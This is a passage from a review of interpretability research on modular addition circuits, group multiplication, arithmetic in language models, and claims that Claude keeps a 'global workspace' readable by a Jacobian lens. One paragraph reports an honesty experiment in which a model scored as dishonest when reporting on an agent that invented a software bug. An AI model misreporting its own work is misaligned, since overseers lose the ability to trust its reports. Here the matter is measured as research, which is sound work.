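All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and doubling the line's angle gives the answer. An MLP layer can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ is then roughly

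$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, or one o'clock again. But the midpoint is only 0.26 from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.26. For 7 + 6, which also gives one o'clock, the right answer scores 0.97. The Clock would give it a score of 1 in both cases. When the numbers are opposite each other, like 10 and 4, the midpoint is the centre, so there is no angle to double.

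Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and measured how much the correct answer's logit depended on the distance between the inputs. They also compared the gradients with respect to the two inputs, which should match in a Pizza but not in a Clock.

| | Fixed attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance (0 to 1, lower suggests Pizza) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
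| Gradient symmetry (higher suggests Pizza) | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

When they kept a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have considered 75% a reasonable fit.

Zhong and colleagues then trained networks with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some seemed to use both. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

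### Are the Clock and the Pizza the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a more general algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem makes it possible to identify a number from a few remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits well at every frequency. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in their experiments.

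Much of the same team ran a second study, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They took one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons by frequency, and plotted each group's inputs. In both networks, the points filled a flat disc, as the Pizza predicts, rather than forming the circle that the Clock predicts. Two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance. After training hundreds of their own networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

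Their own measurements still show a difference between networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention. They label the gap in gradient symmetry "very strong", although some individual networks overlap. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also have an extra component that depends on the sum of the inputs, so attention does a little of the multiplying. The textbook Clock is probably too tidy a description of these networks, but the two kinds of network are the same only in a description that leaves out how much attention contributes.

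### Two accounts of shuffling

The next dispute is about a harder kind of arithmetic, combining rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. The numbers under modular addition also form a group, but unlike addition, combining rearrangements in a different order can change the result.

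Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, mainly studied networks with one hidden layer that received two rearrangements, $a$ and $b$, and had to output the combined one, $ab$. They proposed that the network turns each rearrangement $g$ into a matrix $\rho(g)$, multiplies the two matrices, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

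where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c = ab$. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case.

In the network they examined most closely, two sets of matrices explained about 85% of the variance in the logits and nearly all of the variance in the embeddings. For the more important set, the product $\rho(ab)$ explained only 11% of the variance in the relevant neurons, but removing that product ruined the network's performance.

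Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated this setup and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron helps to answer a simple question, such as whether object 1 ends up in position 5. Suppose the first rearrangement moves object 1 to position $m$, and the second moves whatever is in position $n$ to position 5. Object 1 ends up in position 5 only if $m = n$. A neuron can check this by giving positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting the value of $n$ from the value of $m$:

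- If $m = n$, the result is 0 and the neuron stays silent.
- If $m = 2$ and $n = 4$, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron fires and rules out position 5.
- If $m = 4$ and $n = 2$, the result is −4, which ReLU turns into 0. A second neuron with the signs reversed catches this case.

The 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify any rearrangement. All the rearrangements that put object 1 in position 5 form a coset, and the networks also used other kinds of coset.

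In 128 networks for five objects and 100 for six, more than 99% of the neurons showed some of this structure. Removing the other neurons from the 128 five-object networks left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them. Stander and colleagues also tested predictions specific to their account. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should stop the values from cancelling, and it cut accuracy to zero. Reversing both signs should not reduce accuracy, and it stayed at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then do the work of two, and the loss fell.

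Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in a trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They argue that the logits resemble traces because the network in effect counts how many cosets the right answer shares with each candidate, and this count correlates with the trace. So most of the original evidence fits both explanations.

### A proof as a test

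Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts were partly right. For example, the 24 rearrangements of four objects correspond to the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron, each represented by a matrix that moves the corners onto one another. A neuron's weights depend on where a rearrangement sends one particular corner. The weights are therefore a linear function of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They are also the same for every rearrangement that sends that corner to the same place, which is the coset pattern.

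The new part is how the neurons fit together. Each circuit has a neuron for every pair of corners, $b$ and $b'$, and gives a candidate $z$ for the product of $x$ and $y$ the score

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\, b'\ \mathrm{ReLU}\left(u^{\top}(b - b')\right)$$

where $u$ is a fixed vector. When $z$ is right, the matrix in the middle is the identity, and $b^{\top}b'$ is largest when $b$ and $b'$ are the same corner. But then the ReLU term is zero, so the right answer avoids the heaviest penalties.

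This also explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. For five objects, there are two sets of four-dimensional matrices, but networks learned one far more often. The smallest circuit for the set they learned more often needs 25 neurons, compared with 100 for the other.

Wu and colleagues identified gaps in both earlier accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how ReLU neurons would multiply matrices. In the coset account, a neuron's two inputs cancel for the right rearrangements, but many choices of values would do that, and some would also make the inputs nearly cancel for the wrong rearrangements. The account doesn't specify which values the network uses, and it ignores the bias terms.

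To compare the explanations, the researchers tried to turn each into a proof that the network is accurate. Running all 14,400 possible inputs would prove this, but a good explanation should allow a shorter proof. They used each explanation to build an idealised network. Under the new account, symmetry lets a single run check the idealised network on every input. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer wins by more than that in the idealised network, the real network must also be correct.

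For 100 networks trained on five objects, the results were:

| Method | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not given |

Although the average was 50.4%, the new account proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and almost nothing for about half of them. Many of the failures were informative because the researchers could see how the weights differed from their account. For example, some pairs of corners had no neuron.

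A score of 0% doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues note that they had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a proof, and that they may have made some steps too pessimistic. They also repeated the earlier sign-reversal and similar experiments on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and got results in the same direction. The experiments could have exposed a wrong explanation, but passing them was weak evidence for the coset account.

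### Three accounts of addition in language models

Language models learn addition from ordinary text, and there are at least three accounts of how they add. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They argued that the models add by a version of the Clock. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and others had studied individual neurons in an overlapping set of models and found a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the answer falls in a certain range and another when it leaves a certain remainder after division, and only their combined effect picks out the answer.

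Lindsey and colleagues gave the third account, using attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path computed an approximate total, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem. A circle that repeats every 10 numbers encodes the last digit, and the line encodes the approximate size. A neuron that reads the circle would respond to totals with similar last digits, so someone studying that neuron alone would see a heuristic. The tools can add to the apparent conflict, because transcoders can split a helix into separate lookup tables, according to the joint review of attribution graphs.

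But the two explanations also make conflicting claims about how systematic the computation is. If a model uses one general procedure, shifting a number's position on the helix should change the answer predictably for any pair of numbers. If it uses many separate heuristics, disabling one should affect only the sums it covers. Later work found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses its ordinary base-10 addition for months, and the same neurons for weekdays and hours. This favours a fairly general procedure, at least in that model, but doesn't settle whether the procedure is the Clock.

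### When many explanations pass

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examined this problem by listing every candidate explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the result as showing that different circuits, interpretations and alignments with algorithms can all meet current criteria for the same network.

A network with two hidden neurons shows how this can happen. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

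$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1) \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An arithmetical explanation is that $h_1$ counts the inputs equal to 1, and the network subtracts two from that count if both inputs are 1. A logical explanation is that $h_1 - h_2$ records whether at least one input is 1, $h_2$ records whether both are, and the output is the first quantity minus the second. Both explanations are exact, and both would pass every interchange test on their own variables.

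In this example, choosing between the two explanations makes no practical difference, because they are the same calculation written in different variables. The Clock and the Pizza, by contrast, make different predictions, so experiments can tell them apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* takes the similarly pragmatic view that several explanations may be acceptable if they let people predict and control the network, but that anyone who needs a single correct one will need stricter criteria.

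In 2025, Denis Sutter and others proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, causal abstraction can match any network to any algorithm if the mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's parts can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, language models with random weights, which can't identify indirect objects, achieved perfect interchange accuracy with an algorithm for that task. This is possible because different inputs usually produce different activations. A flexible enough mapping can recover the input from the activations, compute whatever the algorithm requires, and translate the result back into activations, so the mapping performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

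One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as the linear ones in distributed alignment search. This rules out the most extreme cases, but it assumes the network stores its variables linearly. It also doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since both explanations of the two-neuron network use linear mappings.

The proofs of Wu and colleagues suggest also requiring that an explanation reduce the computation needed to verify the network's behaviour. A mapping that itself performs the computation credited to the network would probably fail this test, because checking the mapping would take too much computation. Jason Gross and others had already produced such proofs for networks that pick the largest of four numbers. Wu and colleagues applied the approach to rearrangements, where it gave strong guarantees for about half of their networks. Both tasks are far simpler than predicting text.

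## Do transformers keep intermediate results in a shared workspace?

Some large language models probably keep intermediate results in a format that many later components can use. There is much weaker evidence that these results form one workspace, with a common mechanism controlling which results enter it and where they go. Most of the experiments come from Anthropic and concern its own Claude models, and an outside replication on an open model reproduced only some of the results.

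### Refining a guess, or working in stages?

Because every layer adds to the same stream, researchers can ask what a model would predict if it stopped partway. In 2020, a blogger known as nostalgebraist did this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the stream after an earlier layer $l$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(x^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{l})\right)$$

The logit lens showed that GPT-2's middle layers often gave plausible next words, which later layers gradually changed into the final prediction. This suggested that the network starts with a rough guess and each layer improves it.

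The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true near the output, but readouts from early layers often make no sense. The tuned lens, which Nora Belrose and others developed in 2023, corrects for this with a separate linear map for each layer. Each map is trained to match the model's final prediction, even if the model has not yet computed that prediction at that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found that when a prompt requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the output instead of that step.

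To study whether layers at different depths do different kinds of work, Vedang Lad and others, including Wes Gurnee, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in 2024. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, and changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. Lad's team proposed four stages, in which a model joins word pieces together, builds up features, turns them into candidate predictions and sharpens the prediction. The robustness of the middle layers also fits the idea of gradual refinement, which is compatible with the four stages.

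In 2025, Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts reported results that fit less well with accounts in which layers compute one step after another. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, layers in the second half contributed much less than those in the first, and skipping them had much less effect on later computation. On questions with several steps, they found no evidence that the models used additional layers to combine earlier results. Deeper models seemed to spread the same computation over more layers.

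### The Jacobian lens

Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It describes an activation by the words it would make the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here, each entry measures how much one number in the final stream changes when one number in the stream at layer $l$ changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 prompts:

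$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\,i,\ j \ge i,\ \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{l}}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{lens}(x^{l}) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l\,x^{l})\right)$$

The average covers every position $i$ and every position $j$ at or after it. If $J_l$ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions. The unembedding reads the score of "spider" from the first, but layer $l$ represents spiders in the second, and a later layer adds twice the second number to the first. Then

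$$J_l = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad J_l \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0, while the Jacobian lens gives it 2.

A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to say "spider" with how the model uses the concept in that prompt, such as to count a spider's legs. Averaging over many prompts is meant to leave only the general tendency. Including later positions also helps because, after "Michael Jordan", the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but the model may well use the word soon.

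In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda explains why using the Jacobian works better than fitting a linear map, as the tuned lens does. A fitted map picks up everything that tends to follow from a concept, including results that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change to an activation, which is too small to trigger that later computation, so it mostly reflects what the activation already contains.

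Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, a mathematical analysis from Alibaba, show when the two approaches would agree. Let $f$ be the function from an activation $x$ to the average final stream at present and later positions. If the activations follow a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_f(x)\right] = \mathrm{Cov}\left(f(x),\,x\right)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x)^{-1}$$

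The right-hand side is the slope of the best linear fit, so if activations were normally distributed, averaging Jacobians would give the same map as fitting one. Real activations are not normally distributed, and the two maps can differ. Suppose a concept has strength 0 on 90% of inputs and 2 on the rest, and a later layer outputs an answer of strength $\max(0, x - 1)$, where $x$ is the concept's strength. The best linear fit has a slope of 0.5, because the answer rises from 0 to 1 as the concept goes from 0 to 2. The average slope is only 0.1, because a small change in the concept affects the answer only on the 10% of inputs where the concept is already strong. The Jacobian lens therefore gives the answer much less weight than the linear fit does, in line with Nanda's explanation.

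The lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so together the vectors could describe almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the combinations of a few of these vectors, usually up to 25, with no negative weights. They then split an activation into the closest such combination and a remainder.

### The claim and its evidence

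In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space does a similar job in language models. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and tested the following properties:

| Claimed property | Experiment | Result |
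|---|---|---|
| The model can report what is in it | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "Soccer" for "Rugby" | The model names rugby |
| The model can control what is in it | Ask the model to think about citrus fruits while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" is the top readout in several layers |
| It holds intermediate steps | Swap the unstated step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changes to match in 70% of cases |
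| Many operations can use it | Swap one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question | The answer fits the new item in 76 of 192 trials |
| Routine processing bypasses it | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | The model says the passage is French but continues it in Spanish |
| It occupies the middle layers | Compare the lens vectors of different layers | A distinct block runs from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth |
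| Its capacity is limited | Count how many vectors are active beyond chance | About 25 at a time, explaining at most 10% of the variance |
| The network broadcasts its contents | Measure how strongly the next MLP layer responds to each vector | Up to about ten times as strongly as to random directions |

The method nearly guarantees the first result, since the lens picks directions for their effect on the model's output. It is more surprising that the same directions affect reasoning about words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

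### Swapping a spider for an ant

Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which is not in the prompt. To swap it for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors in a matrix $V$, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the amounts:

$$c = V^{+}x \qquad\qquad x_{\text{patched}} = x + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

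Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which recovers the two amounts, and $\sigma$ exchanges them. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the patch removes 2.8 units of "spider" and adds 2.8 of "ant". It leaves everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. Applying the swap at every position changes the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Swapping the intermediate concept typically worked earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the objection that the "spider" vector already contains some of "8", so that swapping it changes the answer directly. If that were the case, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

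Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For each unstated step, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it in different ways, then split the resulting vector into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part contained only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder worked in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from changing the J-space in later layers. This is some of their best evidence, because they found the averaged vectors without using the lens.

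Two other examples suggest that the model computes results in order. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 had 21 as its top readout about 71% of the way through the network, 42 somewhat later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. In a poem, swapping the planned rhyme "fight" for "light" changed the end of the line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the model also changed the word before the rhyme to suit it.

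Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present in the readout. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match any single token.

### Tasks that don't need it

The tests with Spanish passages included tasks other than naming the language. After the swap to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still detected a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text, so the swap did not change all of the model's information about the language.

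Experiments with line lengths gave a similar result. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the readout, and Claude answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but had no effect on where Claude broke lines.

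In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most severe version, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-step questions but was almost unchanged on multiple-choice questions and judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

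They interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But the form of the answer could explain some of the difference. The tasks the model could still do mostly involved choosing an option or finding a phrase in a text, while those it did worse on mostly required it to produce something new. It also did worse on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, although many such questions need only simple recall.

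The account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it on what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked to pause. They then tested it, without any pause, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The model's dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and ablating the lens vectors for words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. On a second test of honesty, ablation reversed only part of the gain. Nanda thinks several other theories could have suggested the same method, so he gives the result little weight as evidence for this one.

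### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They computed the lens from 25 short prompts instead of 1,000. Anthropic's comparisons suggest that 25 is enough. They also had to create new test questions.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen | Nanda's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts shared between languages | Succeeded for both reading and swapping | – |
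| Typos | Succeeded | – |
| Associations | Low scores, which he counts as a success | The test accepted only one word, but related words ranked high |
| Verbal report | Weak but positive effect of swaps | – |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success | – |
| Distinct block of middle layers | Similar but less clean | The block looks like two or three overlapping bands |
| Multi-step recall | Swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better | The questions may have been too easy |
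| Planning in poetry | Failed | Possibly experimenter error or a weaker model |
| Arithmetic | Failed | Possibly experimenter error or a weaker model |

His explanation for multi-step recall is that the model may not need an intermediate step. Suppose the vectors for countries and capitals are sums of simpler parts:

$$\text{France} = f + n \qquad \text{Paris} = f + k \qquad \text{China} = g + n \qquad \text{Beijing} = g + k$$

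Here $f$ stands for being French, $g$ for being Chinese, $n$ for being a country and $k$ for being a capital. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model could get $f$ from "champagne" and $k$ from "capital", and add them to reach Paris without first identifying France. Swapping France for China would still change the answer from Paris to Beijing, because the swap adds $(g + n) - (f + n) = g - f$. This resembles the additive account of single-step recall.

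The difference in depth between the two swaps is evidence against this explanation in Claude. The Qwen replication has no comparable evidence, so it doesn't show that Qwen uses the intermediate concept. The failures in poetry and arithmetic are also inconclusive. They could reflect a real difference between the models, especially since Csordás and his co-authors had found no sign that earlier Qwen models use their depth step by step in this way. They could also come from the new test questions, which Nanda says the team had not refined much.

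Nanda is nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, mainly because of Anthropic's experiments on Claude. He is less sure about the more specific claims, such as those about capacity and broadcasting, and thinks some of them may not hold in other models.

His team also found that the readout for ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry, contained Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Ablating them had little effect, however, and Nanda calls the finding preliminary.

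### Later work on the lens

Yan and colleagues looked at which pairs of positions contribute most to the average Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounts for most of its total strength. Many of these link a position to itself or a near neighbour, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. The researchers suspected that the weaker pairs mostly add noise, so they built lenses for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest ones. They then counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept was among the top ten words, averaged over six tasks:

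| Pairs used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |

With the strongest 20%, the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4 on the multilingual task but fell from 16.6 to 16.4 on multi-step recall. A higher count isn't always better, since a lens that showed the concept everywhere, even before the model had computed it, would get the highest count. Yan and colleagues did not test whether swaps work better with the new lens, and describe their work as still in progress.

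According to the analysis, the lens may fail in early layers because a linear map becomes a worse approximation as more layers separate the activation from the output. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether the first third of the network has no workspace or has one that the lens can't read.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), a study from MIT, found an important decision that did not depend on the J-space. It examined how models respond to suggested answers, for example when a calculator wrongly gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15. Models often adopted answers they could recognise as wrong. On logic problems, 12 models adopted 93–100% of the invalid solutions they were shown, although 11 of them rejected at least 90% of such solutions when asked to check them and allowed to show their working.

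To see what controls this choice, Kawada and Kellis compared runs in which a model accepted a suggestion with runs in which it did not. They split the activation at the point of decision into its J-space component $P(x)$ and the remainder, and transferred each part separately. For the J-space component, the patched activation is

$$x^{W} = x^{\text{accept}} + P(x^{\text{reject}}) - P(x^{\text{accept}})$$

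They report that this component contained none of the information that determined whether Llama used the suggestion, and that the same separation appeared in Qwen. A model's statements about a suggestion and its use of that suggestion can therefore depend on different parts of the activation.

This is consistent with the claim that the J-space holds intermediate results, because Gurnee and colleagues expect some processing to bypass it. But they can't predict which tasks will bypass it. They suggest that automatic processing could be defined as processing that doesn't depend on the J-space, and under that definition no experiment could refute the claim that automatic tasks bypass it. Weighing a calculator's answer against one's own doesn't seem obviously automatic. However, Kawada and Kellis traced numerical answers, and the original swaps worked worst on numbers.

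### A set of representations or one mechanism?

Anthropic invited several researchers to comment on the findings and published their responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, see many functional parallels between the brain's workspace and the J-space, but also two differences. They expect the brain's workspace to rely on dedicated neurons and on loops that keep information active. The J-space uses the same units as everything else in the model, and a single pass has no loops, although successive layers may partly make up for their absence.

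They initially objected that Gurnee and colleagues had not shown ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that mixed the embeddings of two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the network's depth, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The switch also appeared in the full activation, so it is not just a product of the lens.

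Patrick Butlin and three co-authors separate three claims, each stronger than the last:

- **A privileged set.** Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **A privileged stream.** These representations also belong together, for example because they compete for space or because the same mechanisms control their entry and their effects.
- **A workspace in the full sense.** The stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

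They think the evidence for a set is strong. They see signs of a stream but don't think Gurnee and colleagues have established one. The original work does not claim to have found separate modules.

Some results suggest that concepts compete for space in the workspace. When Claude read a list of animals followed by a list of colours, the colours displaced the animals in the readout within a few items. When the words were unrelated, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any time. Claude could hold two concepts at once, but it had trouble doing multi-step arithmetic while holding a concept. These measurements may understate the workspace's capacity because they count only concepts with single-token names.

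Other results suggest that the same concept can have different functions at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Ablating the concept's lens vector in the early part of the workspace hardly affected Claude's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when asked for something else. In later layers, the same ablation made Claude less likely to produce the concept under either instruction. Either a single workspace or several mechanisms that happen to use similar directions could produce these results.

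The evidence for broadcasting can also be interpreted another way. Butlin and his co-authors note that the lens selects directions that influence the output, so these directions should have large effects inside the network, possibly by unrelated routes. The best evidence for a shared route comes from attention heads that seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one position to another. When researchers inserted a concept, Claude reported it 54% of the time. Ablating the top 1% of these heads reduced that rate to 9%, while ablating random heads did not reduce it. But the researchers selected the heads by average score, and a head could score highly by copying only some of the J-space well. Butlin and his co-authors would be more convinced by heads that copy most of it accurately.

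## How independent are the checks, and how far do findings carry over?

Many of the checks on these theories are only partly independent. Researchers often test the work of past co-authors, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude's activations. Findings about what a mechanism does, and when it appears during training, seem to carry over to other models better than findings about where in the model it is. However, the clearest evidence on timing and location comes from simple attention heads in small models.

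### Five ways in which mechanisms can match

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases, and asks what one could conclude from this about any other model. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so if someone retrained the model from different random weights, other heads might track noun phrases.

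Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because no two brains are identical. They compare cells by function, connections, activity over time and other properties. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five such axes for language models and applies them to induction heads:

| Axis | What two mechanisms would share | Induction heads |
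|---|---|---|
| Functional | The same job | Found in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Similar |
| Positional | The same layer, or the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | Their connections to other components | They work with a previous-token head |
| Configurational | The same region or structure in the space of weights or activations | Trott knows of no study |

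Trott considers a functional match the minimum for saying that two models have the same circuit, though matches on the other axes make the claim more convincing. The axes also help researchers state what a replication has shown. In the Pythia models, individual heads changed roles during training while the algorithm for picking the right name stayed fairly stable, so a claim about function would have held up even though a list of heads would not.

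He suggests two reasons why induction heads are so widespread. The heads work with sequences of tokens, which are what the model processes, and continuing a repeated sequence directly helps predict the next token. By this reasoning, mechanisms that researchers define by a human category, such as noun phrases, may be less likely to recur.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested two of the axes, timing and position, on previous-token heads. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random seeds. He ran them on ten English stories at 16 points during training. He scored each head by the average share of attention it gives from each token to the one just before it, leaving out the first token of each sentence. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

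In all four model sizes, the highest score rose sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest score. In larger models, the score began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

The heads' position was much less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others. Across sizes, the score showed only some tendency to peak in the middle layers.

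Trott also correlated the training curves of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and rise once will be highly correlated, so these figures are weaker evidence than the shared timing of the rise.

He deliberately chose an easy case, a very simple mechanism in closely related models. He also measured only where the heads attend, so the test doesn't show that they do the same job. In the GPT-2 family, for example, zeroing the head with the highest induction score had little or no effect on copying.

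Extending the test to other models is difficult because most developers don't release versions trained from different random seeds or copies saved during training. Trott adds that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones, since companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. A finding that holds in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama may therefore not hold in a model with an unusual design or training data.

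### Checking studies by running their code

Before asking whether a finding carries over, one can ask whether the study's own code supports it. *The Story is Not the Science*, from the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University, tested an AI system that does this. The system, built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has three jobs:

- **Coherence.** It compares the stated plan, the code, the results and the conclusions.
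- **Reproducibility.** It runs the code. A separate session then repeats the study without seeing the original report, and its results should be within 5% of the reported ones.
- **Generalisability.** It looks for at least one example of the finding in a new model and one on new data.

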